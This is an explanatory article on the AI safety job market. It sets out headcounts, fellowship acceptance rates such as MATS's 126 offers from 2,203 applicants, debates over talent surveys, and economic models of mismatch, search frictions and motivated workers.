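# Why AI safety employers report a talent shortage while rejecting most applicants

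## What is the shortage, and who is being turned away?

AI safety is the field of research, policy and support work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. Organisations in this young field say they need more people. Their job advertisements draw hundreds of applications, yet many posts stay open for months. Most people in the field believe that little time remains to prepare for very capable AI, so leaving a post empty for a month should count as a serious loss.

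An organisation can have many applicants for one opening and few qualified ones for another. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a three-month programme for people who want policy jobs. One round drew thousands of applications, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that has done much to spread the idea of a talent shortage. At the same time, IAPS was looking for someone to help run the programme and heard from only a few qualified people.

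### How big the field is, and who hires

Nobody has published a reliable headcount for 2026. In late April, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) gathered the public writing on hiring in the field and listed a current headcount among the information still missing. The best recent estimate, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400, and 80,000 Hours' estimate for 2017 was a few dozen.

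McAleese's figure of 1,100 is probably low, because he added up the staff of the organisations he listed, which leaves out university researchers who work on the same problems under another label. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from February 2026, uses a looser definition and estimates "only a few thousand people". By either estimate, this is a tiny labour market, and six kinds of employer make up most of it.

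Small non-profits do a good deal of the technical research. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to use a model safely when nobody can be sure it is trustworthy. The 68 technical groups active in McAleese's data had about 620 people, or roughly nine each, and that average includes teams inside large companies. Żurek observes that almost every operations job (contracts, payroll, recruitment, events) in a small organisation calls for some familiarity with AI safety, while a bigger one can hire finance staff without it.

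Frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, have their own safety teams and can pay more than any charity can. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that all of these companies' safety-focused staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of that column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives Olson's total as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Such totals depend heavily on who counts as safety staff. Olson's figure for OpenAI alone is about 200, while McAleese listed 15 people there in technical safety.

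Governments started hiring for AI safety late. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models and advise officials, and the European AI Office oversees the EU's rules for AI. The British institute, with 50 technical staff, was the largest entry on McAleese's technical list. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree.

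Think tanks such as IAPS and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) produce legal and policy research that they hope governments will use. It is hard to say what they want in a candidate. Żurek compiled a list of useful traits from five posts, including knowledge of how agencies work, expertise in chips or Chinese industry, and a willingness to accept partial wins. No single job needs them all, and Żurek found almost no recent public information about which ones these employers lack.

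Funders employ very few people but largely decide which other jobs exist. Żurek, citing the former grantmaker Julian Hazell, puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at between 30 and 60. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money.

Fellowship programmes are unusual employers because they take people on only for a while and then send them out to look for work. A fellowship is a funded programme of some months in which newcomers work under a mentor, often as a route to a job. MATS and Astra are well-known examples in research, and the Tarbell Fellowship does something similar for journalists. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that accept people from outside the universities and AI companies and that are free or cover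 participants' costs. Most do not require a doctorate, and they typically open for applications briefly, once or twice a year. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, expect around 2,000 people to train as research fellows in 2026 and around 300 as fellows in everything else. That one-year intake is about twice the entire workforce that McAleese counted in 2025.

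### The people who do not get in

Żurek writes that employers filling senior operations posts must mostly choose between junior candidates who share the organisation's aims and experienced ones who do not, or who cannot yet show that they do. The same is true of much of the wider applicant pool.

Many of the junior applicants are students or recent graduates, often in computer science, who came in through university groups and fellowships. They care about the problem and need supervision. The experienced applicants are new to the field. They come from technology, law, government, consulting and public health, and some have worked for decades. Both groups fall short of the hiring bar, the minimum expected quality or fit at which an employer will make an offer, though usually for different reasons.

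The experienced group tends to lack what people in the field call context: a working knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organisations and disputes, which many employers expect new hires to have already. For people whose job is to recruit and train others, Żurek says context also includes an understanding of extreme risks, a wide network of contacts and sound opinions on strategy, and argues that reading groups cannot teach much of it. Żurek had organised effective altruism groups, about as close a background as exists, and still calls the road from there "long and bumpy".

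### What "shortage" can mean

The usual vocabulary comes from the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Its wiki entry *Constraints on effective altruism* describes two hypothetical organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year, enough to pay more staff, but has been hiring for a year without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million and can only just cover its current costs, so it could not afford to hire the several suitable people who wrote to it asking for work.

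An organisation is talent-constrained if it has money to employ more people but cannot find suitable ones, and funding-constrained if it has suitable candidates but not enough money to employ them. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* defines the terms by whether skilled labour or money mainly limits an organisation's work, and treats them as two ends of a spectrum. Some organisations are not on that spectrum. One with both money and candidates may still be unable to grow because its managers have no spare time.

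An older definition does not require any jobs to be on offer. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), called a cause constrained by a type of talent if adding one paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than adding that worker's salary in cash. Todd also expressed this as a comparison of elasticities, between how much output rises for a given proportional increase in the talent and how much it rises for the same proportional increase in the money needed to hire that talent at market rates.

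So the word "shortage" covers at least three situations, and it helps to keep them apart.

The simplest kind of shortage is an unfilled vacancy, where an employer has budgeted for the salary and advertised the job but hires nobody. This is Organisation A's problem, and it is what most applicants picture when they hear that a field is short of talent.

Then there is work that nobody has the money to do. 80,000 Hours writes that a few thousand people are far too few for the problems AI may bring. That may well be correct about the size of the task, but it doesn't mean there are jobs to apply for. In a small example from Żurek's review, employers want people who can secure AI systems against theft and attack, but very few programmes train them, and the gap will remain until somebody founds and pays for more.

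An employer may also highly value one more excellent person. If the best researchers achieve far more than the typical one, an organisation can have no vacancy and still be willing to give up a large donation to gain or keep someone outstanding. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, from November 2018, warns against inferring too much from such valuations. A hiring round (one recruitment process, from advertisement to offer or closure) takes staff time and brings delay and risk, so an employer can highly value the colleague it hired last year and still sensibly decide not to look for another.

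### Where the claim came from

Most of the early numbers describe effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, rather than AI safety specifically. They matter here because Coefficient Giving funds a large part of both, the same people apply to organisations in both, and AI safety non-profits adopted many of the movement's recruiting practices. No comparable series of surveys covers AI safety alone.

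AI safety was already one of Todd's examples in 2015. Two academic centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, had just won large grants and looked unlikely to fill all their positions. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining good proposals. Other wealthy donors were willing to pay for researchers but thought there were too few good ones. Todd thought higher salaries would do little, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested. Some funders worried instead that the research might not be tractable at all, and were waiting for someone to show progress.

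80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reported on a survey of 16 organisations in August 2016. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reported on a survey a year later, which people still quote. On a scale from 0 to 4, leaders rated their organisations 2.5 for talent constraint and 1.2 for funding constraint. They also estimated that doubling their funding over three years would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, would let them do 49% more, with answers weighted by size of organisation. When asked how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years, they gave a median answer of $1 million for a senior person and $250,000 for a junior one.

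Talent ranked ahead of funding on two differently worded questions, so that ordering is probably real. The dollar figures are much less reliable. The average for a senior hire fell from $7.6 million to $3.6 million when the analysts removed one outlier. Most of the 38 respondents answered at a leaders' gathering, many of them quickly, and on one of the harder questions many gave their answer the wrong way round. The sample also mixed groups concerned with AI risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the global-poverty charity evaluator GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. The figures for recent hires measure the value of a particular excellent person, so they are not evidence of a vacancy.

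80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* found much the same, with the talent rating up to 2.8. By then the slogan was attracting criticism. In May 2018, a commenter on the forum post *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, which split the question up by cause, complained that the claim really described organisations labelled effective altruist, a small part of the places where a person might do good.

80,000 Hours conceded much of this in the November 2018 article and accepted part of the blame for the confusion. It argued that fields are usually short of particular skills rather than of talent in general. For AI, it named machine-learning researchers who could do field-defining work and understood the safety problem, people able to run a non-profit of under fifty staff, and two kinds of policy specialist. It added that posts with narrower profiles are harder to fill, so a talent gap may be evidence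 that most people *cannot* easily help. In April 2019 the charity added a note to the 2015 essay, warning that it might mislead anyone who hadn't read the later clarifications.

Later survey evidence is thinner. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* had 25 respondents at the forum and seven from other organisations. By 2026 the claim had become about shortages in particular kinds of role. According to Żurek, the field has plenty of young researchers but lacks grantmakers, heads of operations, and senior researchers who could mentor the young ones. Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. 80,000 Hours now writes that typically only a small fraction of applicants have what employers want, and that those few tend to get several offers. Some of the needs date back to at least 2018, when leaders in that year's survey put experience in operations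 or management near the top of what their organisations would need over the next five years.

People inside and outside the field have proposed several explanations for why employers report a shortage yet reject most applicants. Applicants may have the wrong skills, or there may be too few senior staff to supervise them. Selection may be costly and unreliable, and employers may fear a bad hire more than an empty post. Personal networks, location and visa rules may exclude people before anyone judges their work. Funding may take a long time to produce jobs. Sceptics argue more simply that employers are choosy and were never short of people.

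## How many people apply, and what share are accepted?

Many AI safety programmes don't announce how many applications they receive or how many offers they make, the two numbers needed to calculate an acceptance rate. The most detailed public account comes from MATS, a research fellowship, which in 2026 counted how many applicants remained after each stage of its selection.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

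MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for its summer 2026 cohort, or 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Each applicant is counted once, regardless of how many mentors they applied to.

Applicants began by describing their background and motivation and choosing one or more research tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest against written criteria. In the empirical track, by far the largest, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience far removed from the work on offer counted for 60% of its normal value. The highest scorers then chose particular mentors or research groups, which MATS calls streams. Each stream reviewed its own applicants, invited some to an interview or a work test (a sample task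 set during selection), and ranked the ones it might take.

| Stage | People left | Share of all applicants | Lost since the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 212 |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% | 1,187 |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 285 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 330 |
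| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 63 |

Of the applicants who missed out, 57% were cut at the scoring stage, before any mentor had looked at them. MATS deliberately let a large number through the first screen, then used the score to shrink the pool to a size its mentors could review. Getting through therefore depended on how many other people scored higher, so being cut doesn't show that someone was below the standard for a fellow. Mentors then declined to rank about three quarters of the applicants who reached them. The 63 people on the waiting list came closest, since at least one stream had ranked them, though too low for an offer.

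The number of places hardly changes with the number of applicants. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, but its applicant pool varies widely. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, 878 for the seventh, 1,454 for the eighth, 1,296 for the ninth, and 2,210 for the tenth (summer 2026, before seven duplicates were removed). The tenth cohort's 126 offers give an acceptance rate of 5.7%, but the same number of offers would have given a rate of 14% in the seventh. The rate could therefore fall that far without anyone raising the hiring bar.

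Offer rates also differ by track. About 6.4% of the people who chose the empirical track received an offer, compared with 5.4% for technical governance, 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. These rates are only a rough guide because many people chose several tracks, and an offer counts in every track its recipient chose. MATS writes that applicants to theory and compute infrastructure had better odds than those to the empirical track at most stages. Its counts don't support that, because compute infrastructure did worse at every stage and theory did better only when mentors ranked applicants.

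### Other fellowships

Other programmes appear to be even harder to get into than MATS, which is famous for its selectivity. Żurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, citing her own research, which was still unpublished in April 2026. Other programmes' public figures roughly fit this. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, puts its acceptance rate at about 3% and the range for similar programmes at 1% to 5%. It takes about 25 people at a time, so a 3% rate implies over 800 applicants.

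ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, may be even more selective. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant who blogs as yeedrag (2025) recalled that about 20% of applicants reached the second round, 3% reached the final round and 1% received an offer. The 20% matches ERA's *About the Fellowship*, which says that roughly the top 20% get first interviews. The 1% is hearsay, but it could be right. ERA plans 30 to 35 places for winter 2027, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and filling that many at 1% would take at least 3,000 applicants. Żurek mentions a few fellowships that receive thousands of applications per cohort.

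Doctoral funding appears about as selective as MATS. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate, chose 14 fellows from 240 applications in 2026, or 5.8%, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). Applications had risen 35% in a year. SPAR, an unpaid online programme that pairs beginners with mentors on research projects, is easier to get into, with an acceptance rate of about 18% in autumn 2025, according to yeedrag.

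Even so, some fellowships do not fill their places. Żurek identified 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and found that most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few took fewer people than they had room for. She suspects that too few applicants met the basic requirements. ERA similarly warns that the size of each of its streams may vary with the quality of the applicant pool. These programmes could easily fill their places, but they would rather leave one empty than accept a fellow they have doubts about. Employers make the same choice when they leave a post open, though an empty fellowship place is a smaller loss.

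Even at these rates, Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, in line with the forecast by Kairos and Constellation. Not all of them will be new to the field, because some people do more than one fellowship. Christopher Clay examined over 600 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that more than 10% had done another fellowship afterwards.

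### Single jobs

Ordinary vacancies draw fewer applicants than the big fellowships, but each is usually for only one person. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post. Most of the other evidence on individual jobs covers effective altruism as a whole, as the early talent surveys did.

Ball (2025), in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, described applying for about 25 jobs in the first part of that year. Each had drawn hundreds of applicants, in most cases between 300 and 400, and one at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had drawn over 1,200. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that five hiring rounds she had run there drew 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants, though she thought a recent round for a careers adviser had reached about 500.

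She also doubted that such crowds were typical of useful jobs. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 715 openings at the time, and she guessed that only 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists, too few for hundreds of them to apply to every post. Ball answered that she meant all applicants, many of whom had never called themselves effective altruists. Both can be right. A post may have 300 applicants of whom very few know or care much about the employer's purpose, and an employer who requires that knowledge or concern will consider the pool small.

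The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism community and runs events for it, has published a fuller record in *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?*. It covers both job applications and offers between January 2021 and April 2022.

| Organisation | Year | Role | Applications | Offers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2026 | Research fellowship | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
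| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2026 | PhD fellowship | 240 | 14 (fellows chosen) | 5.8% |
| Pivotal | 2026 | Research fellowship | – | About 25 (places) | About 3% |
| ERA | Winter 2026 | Research fellowship | – | – | About 1% (yeedrag) |
| SPAR | Autumn 2025 | Online mentoring | – | – | About 18% (yeedrag) |
| Unnamed AI safety organisation | – | Special projects | 670 | – | – |
| Open Philanthropy | 2025 | One post | Over 1,200 | – | – |
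| 80,000 Hours | By 2025 | Five rounds | 91 to 137 each | – | – |
| CEA | 2021–22 | Seven core roles | About 54 each | 7 | 1.9% |

### Why a low rate does not measure difficulty

One person can apply to many places, so a 1% acceptance rate doesn't mean that 99% of the people looking for AI safety work fail to find it.

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to 20 of 100 open posts. That makes 20,000 applications, or 200 per post if they are spread evenly. If each post goes to a different person, each employer accepts 0.5% of its applications, but 10% of applicants get a job.

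More generally, let *n* people send *k* applications each for *m* posts, with each post going to a different person. The acceptance rate per application is *m*/(*nk*), while the share of people who get a job is *m*/*n*, which is *k* times as large. If everyone in the example sent 40 applications instead of 20, each employer's acceptance rate would halve to 0.25%, but the same number of people would get jobs. A falling acceptance rate can therefore mean either that jobs have become scarcer or that people are applying more widely.

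Ten percent is still low, and 900 people in the example have no job. But it is the figure that describes applicants' prospects, and no single employer can calculate it from only the applications it receives.

SPAR applicants can apply to several projects, and mentors judge each application separately. In autumn 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of applicants to one or two projects got into at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The choice of project also mattered, as the most popular one had 249 applications and the least popular had five.

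Extra applications seem to help, but by less than pure luck would predict. Suppose people in the lowest group sent 1.5 applications on average. If each application were an independent draw, it would have succeeded about 9% of the time, and someone who sent eight would have had a 52% chance of at least one success. The actual figure for six to ten applications was 33%. The most likely reason is that one person's applications are not independent, because a weak CV hurts their chances with every mentor. People may also take less care over their eighth application than their first. On the other hand, those who apply widely may be keener or stronger to begin with, in which case even the rise from 13% to 33% overstates what the extra applications achieved. MATS has the same problem interpreting its own figures. Some of its applicants choose one or two streams and others more than 20, and MATS's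 *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* points out that strong applicants naturally have more streams that suit them.

The worked example overstates the average applicant's chances, because in practice one strong candidate can collect several offers while many others get none. yeedrag, for example, applied to seven programmes and received offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA, then accepted Astra's and turned down a final interview at LASR Labs in London. The number of offers therefore also overstates how many people the field takes in, unless declined places go to other applicants.

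Rejected applicants can try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that people who had applied before were more likely to receive an offer than newcomers, mostly because a larger share of them got past the early stages. They may have improved since their last application, or the weaker ones may not have reapplied. Either way, someone willing to apply more than once has a better chance of becoming a MATS fellow than the acceptance rate for any one cohort suggests.

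One commenter on Ball's post claimed, without giving data, that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy were nonsense or close to it, because people now use automated tools to fill in forms. If the number was 800 and the round led to one hire, the acceptance rate was 0.08% of all applications and 0.25% of the serious ones. As Ball replied, 400 serious applicants for one post is still a lot.

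*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), whose author collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, divides rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, long shots, and people who applied for the wrong kind of work. Visas, location or money rule out some others regardless of ability. The author does not estimate the size of each group. At MATS, 212 applicants clearly fell short at the first screen and 63 just missed an offer. The counts alone don't show how many of the 1,802 unsuccessful applicants in between were unsuitable and how many were suitable but scored lower than others.

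### The argument over CEA's figures

The longest public argument about how to interpret an acceptance rate took place in the comments under *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?*. Both sides had the same data, and neither persuaded the other.

CEA analysed 12 of the 34 roles in its recruitment system. It left out roles that were still open, roles that other teams had tracked separately, and its operations team's roles. Seven of the 12 were core roles, which CEA had actively advertised. The other five were "expressions of interest", which let people put their names forward for jobs that CEA was not yet trying to fill. Core roles drew an average of 54 applications each, and 48% of those applicants passed the initial screening. CEA hired 4.7% of those who passed the screening and 9.5% of those who reached the next stage.

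CEA first reported that 2.4% of all applicants for its core roles were hired. A commenter objected that this figure left out a core role for which no one was hired, and that dividing all hires by all applications gave 1.85%. CEA agreed and corrected the post. It had made seven offers for the seven core roles (two for one role and none for another), and all were accepted.

The sharper disagreement was over a comparison with other employers. CEA compared its product manager job, which had 52 applicants and led to one offer, with figures for the same role from Ashby, a recruiting platform whose customers include fast-growing technology companies. In its summary, CEA described an applicant's chance of an offer as similar to the industry average.

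The commenter thought this was badly misleading. Ashby's customers hired about 4% of applicants, but only about half of their offers were accepted, so they had made offers to roughly 8%. CEA had made offers to 1.9%. The gap remained after the obviously unqualified were removed. Among applicants who passed the first screen, 17% received an offer in the Ashby data and about 4% did at CEA. Among those who reached a late interview, the figures were 40% and 14%. The commenter added that CEA's offer rate was close to that of McKinsey, a consultancy known for being very selective, and that some people with several good offers would have turned CEA down.

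CEA replied that the size of a pool depends heavily on where the job is advertised. When it later hired another product manager, the advertisement reached some general job boards and drew 113 applicants, up from 52 in the first round. By the commenter's measure CEA had become twice as selective, but its hiring standard had hardly changed, and the person hired in the first round would have been a top candidate in the second. None of the first-round finalists had ever held the title of product manager, and CEA's representative doubted that technology companies were choosing from finalists with so little direct experience. People who seemed a good fit often declined to apply when CEA approached them, and some well-connected contacts would not pass the advertisement on because they thought the product managers they knew would not want the job. CEA said everyone accepted its offers because its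 applicants were keener on the employer than a technology company's applicants usually are.

CEA removed the disputed sentence from its summary, and its representative later regretted including the comparison. But CEA never accepted that its data showed a large difference in selectivity.

The commenter was right on the narrow question of offers. Applicants to CEA were much less likely to receive one than applicants to Ashby's customers. The gap is fourfold for offers but about twofold for hires, because those companies must make two offers to get one employee. The larger gap still matters to an applicant, because an offer is worth the same to them even if most people who receive one turn it down.

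CEA was right that the odds of being accepted are a poor measure of the hiring standard. An acceptance rate compares the number of places with the number of applicants, regardless of how good the applicants are. If experienced product managers never apply, an employer can reject 51 out of 52 people and still hire someone less experienced than it wanted. Applicants will then find the job very hard to get even though the employer struggles to fill it. The commenter came close to this point near the end of the exchange, suggesting that young people with excellent academic records and little work experience might do better to get some experience elsewhere before applying.

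The data are too limited to support much more than that. The benchmark is based on one CEA post and one offer, and all the core roles together produced only seven offers. The benchmark is also several years old, and CEA is not an AI safety organisation.

### Missing counts

AI safety programmes tend to advertise what their participants went on to do, but not how many applicants they rejected. Anthropic says that over 40% of its earlier fellows received a full-time offer from the company. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of the first Astra cohort are in full-time AI safety jobs, and LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. None of these three announcements includes the number of applicants. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* lists the selection steps (a written submission, an automated assessment, a paid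 work test and an interview) but not how many applicants it expects to remain after each.

No central record of applications exists for ordinary jobs, even at the organisations best placed to keep one. Ball asked a member of staff whether any of the paid posts on the 80,000 Hours job board attracted few or no applicants, but they could not tell her because each employer keeps its own figures. The public counts come almost entirely from fellowships and charities, and none in the table comes from a frontier AI company or a government institute. Those companies and institutes make up a large part of the field, and their applicant pools may be quite different.

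Nobody appears to have published the most useful figures here, which are how many different people are looking for work in AI safety and how many of them find it within, say, a year. One commenter on the CEA post proposed a survey question to measure "unemployment" within effective altruism, meaning the share of people who want a job at an organisation in the movement but don't have one. In the commenter's example, 50 people with the same skill all apply for the same five jobs, so each job accepts 2% of its applicants and 90% of the people are left without one. Another commenter suggested tracking openings, hires and departures instead, as the US government does for the whole economy, but doubted it would be worth the effort. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, somebody is already building a shared database of rejected applicants for organisations to consult.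 If enough employers contributed, it could also be used to count rejected applicants.

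## How can empty posts and surplus applicants exist in one job market?

If every worker could do every job equally well, a job market could not have both empty posts and rejected applicants for long. An employer with an empty post would hire someone whom another employer had turned away, until either the posts or the applicants ran out. With 20 posts and 1,004 applicants, all 20 posts would fill and 984 people would not get one. With more posts than applicants, every applicant would be hired and some posts would stay empty.

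Real job markets nearly always have both. Economists have several explanations, and none of them depends on anything peculiar to AI safety.

### Workers and jobs differ

This time, ten of the same 20 posts are senior and ten are junior. Only four of the 1,004 people have the experience for the senior posts, and the other 1,000 all apply for the junior ones. The employers hire four senior people and ten juniors, which leaves six posts empty and 990 people rejected. Employers and applicants both have good reason to complain, even though nobody has acted foolishly. Advertising the junior posts more widely would only add to the rejections.

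Economists call this mismatch. *Mismatch* (Shimer, 2005) models an economy as many small labour markets, each for one occupation in one place. Markets with more workers than jobs have unemployment and markets with more jobs than workers have vacancies, so the economy as a whole has both even though no single market does. Shimer's example of a mismatched worker is a former steelworker who stays near a closed plant, hoping it will reopen.

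Chance alone produces a good deal of mismatch when markets are small. Suppose workers and jobs are assigned to markets at random, with an average of ten of each per market. By Shimer's formula, about 18% of workers will have no job and the same share of jobs will be empty, although there are as many jobs as workers overall. With an average of a hundred of each, both figures fall to about 6%. A tiny field that divides its jobs into many specialisms should therefore have a larger share of empty posts and unsuccessful applicants than a large field.

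In Shimer's model, unemployed people find work when they retrain or move, when new jobs open where they already are, or when someone there leaves a job. For the 990 in the example, that means gaining senior experience, waiting for employers to create junior posts, or replacing juniors who move on. Only the first of these also helps to fill the six senior posts. (Whether AI safety applicants really lack the experience that employers want is a question for the evidence on skills.)

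In a related group of models, called stock-flow matching, only a few pairings of worker and job would work at all. A new job seeker can check every open post fairly quickly, and if none suits them they must wait for new ones. Employers are in the same position. Existing candidates have probably already seen a post that has been open for months, so whoever fills it is likely to be a newcomer.

### Searching takes time

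Suppose instead that there are six more people suited to the empty senior posts. They may not have heard of the jobs, the employers may not have heard of them, or both may still be considering other options. Economists call these obstacles search frictions. Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides won the 2010 economics Nobel for their work on them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010) describes the standard model.

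The matching function, *m*(*u*, *v*), gives the number of hires per month when *u* people are looking for work and *v* posts are open. More job seekers or more posts mean more hires, and doubling both doubles the hires. The ratio *v*/*u* measures how tight the market is. In a tighter market, people find jobs faster and employers take longer to fill posts.

In US data, according to Shimer, a 10% rise in the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people goes with a rise of about 3% in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. At that rate, doubling the number of vacancies would increase monthly hires by only about 23%. Doubling the number of job seekers would increase hires by about 62%, but each seeker's chance of finding a job that month would fall by 19%. There is no reason to expect exactly these numbers in AI safety. The general point is that extra applicants lead to some extra hires but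 make it harder for the other applicants to get hired.

In this model, there are always both job seekers and vacancies. People keep leaving or losing jobs, and they need time to find new ones. If 2% of workers lose their jobs each month and 30% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles where the two flows balance, at 2/(2 + 30), or about 6%. Employers also keep creating vacancies. If hardly any posts were open, a new one would fill almost at once, so recruiting would cost little and more employers would try it. Employers stop adding vacancies when the expected cost of filling one equals the profit the new worker would bring.

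The matching function lumps all the obstacles to hiring together. Pissarides meant it to stand for both imperfect information and differences between workers and jobs, without modelling either in detail. It can therefore fit the data well without showing whether workers and employers are slow to find each other or the workers don't suit the jobs. The difference matters because better advertising can help suitable people find posts, but it won't help if there are no suitable people to reach.

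### Why pay may not solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to change salaries. Employers with 1,000 applicants for ten junior posts could offer less until most applicants lost interest, and employers with empty senior posts could offer more.

Shimer's model allows empty posts and surplus applicants to exist together because workers are scarce in some parts of the market and plentiful in others. Where they are scarce, pay rises to the full value of what a worker produces, but vacancies remain because higher pay can't immediately create more qualified people. Where they are plentiful, pay falls until workers are no better off with a job than without one. That doesn't fit most rejected applicants, who would gladly take the job at the advertised salary, so something must be stopping employers from cutting pay.

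Weiss (1986) offers an explanation in *Job Queues and Layoffs in Labor Markets with Flexible Wages*, first published in 1980. Employers can't judge applicants' ability precisely, and abler people usually have better alternatives, so a pay cut drives away the best applicants first.

Suppose a strong worker produces work worth 100 and won't accept a wage below 60, while a weak one produces 50 and will accept 40. The employer can't tell them apart. If it offers 60, equal numbers of both apply, the average hire produces 75, and the employer keeps 15. If it offers 40, only weak workers apply and it keeps 10. So it offers 60, even if more people apply than it can hire. A rejected applicant can't get hired by offering to work for 45, because only a weak worker would make that offer.

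Weiss describes a case from 1975, when the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center planned to lay off 10% of its staff. The workers voted to take a 10% pay cut instead, but management refused on the grounds that "the best workers would quit".

The argument depends on employers being bad at judging quality. If they had a perfect test, they could pay each person according to what that person would produce, and they would not need a queue. The argument also explains surplus applicants but not empty posts, because an employer that pays enough to have a queue of acceptable people should be able to fill its posts.

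A job can also attract many applicants simply because it is a good job. In one version of the search model that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes, employers advertise their pay and workers choose where to apply. Better-paid jobs attract more applicants, until the lower chance of being hired offsets the higher pay.

### When people work for a cause

Pay also works differently when workers care about the employer's purpose. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak assume that such workers get some personal satisfaction when a project succeeds, as well as any bonus. Effort depends on the sum of the two, so an employer can offer a smaller bonus to workers who get more satisfaction and still get the same effort.

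*Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents* (Ghatak, 2026) gives a simple version. If success is worth 1 to the employer, the employer should offer a bonus of 0.5 to a worker who doesn't care about the cause, and that worker will supply effort of 0.5. The employer should offer only 0.3 to a worker who personally values success at 0.4, and that worker will supply effort of 0.7. Because the second worker works harder for a smaller bonus, employers have a sound reason to look for mission alignment, a candidate's commitment to the employer's purpose, even if it means rejecting people who could do the job.

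It may also make employers reluctant to raise the pay for a post that stays empty, because they fear attracting people who mainly want the money. Field experiments have produced conflicting evidence on how justified that fear is.

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, tested how advertised pay affects who applies for a job. The charity BRAC was recruiting women in Uganda as part-time community health workers. Some leaflets said they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), and others said they would earn at least 7,000 (about $2). According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, the higher figure increased applications from two to three per vacancy, but put off women who had done voluntary health work before. After two years, workers recruited with the higher figure were 14 percentage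 points more likely to have quit and had carried out fewer pre- and postnatal checks. The higher figure seems to have made the job look more like a business than a service.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from Zambia, where the government advertised a new health job with two kinds of poster, one stressing career prospects and the other service to the community. The career posters attracted applicants who were more able on average but less public-spirited. The most able applicants, however, were equally public-spirited whichever poster had attracted them. Very able people have good alternatives, so those who apply for a modest rural health job tend to care about it. The selection panels hired mainly from the most able applicants, and the recruits from the career posters made 29% more household visits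 than the others. In the communities they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

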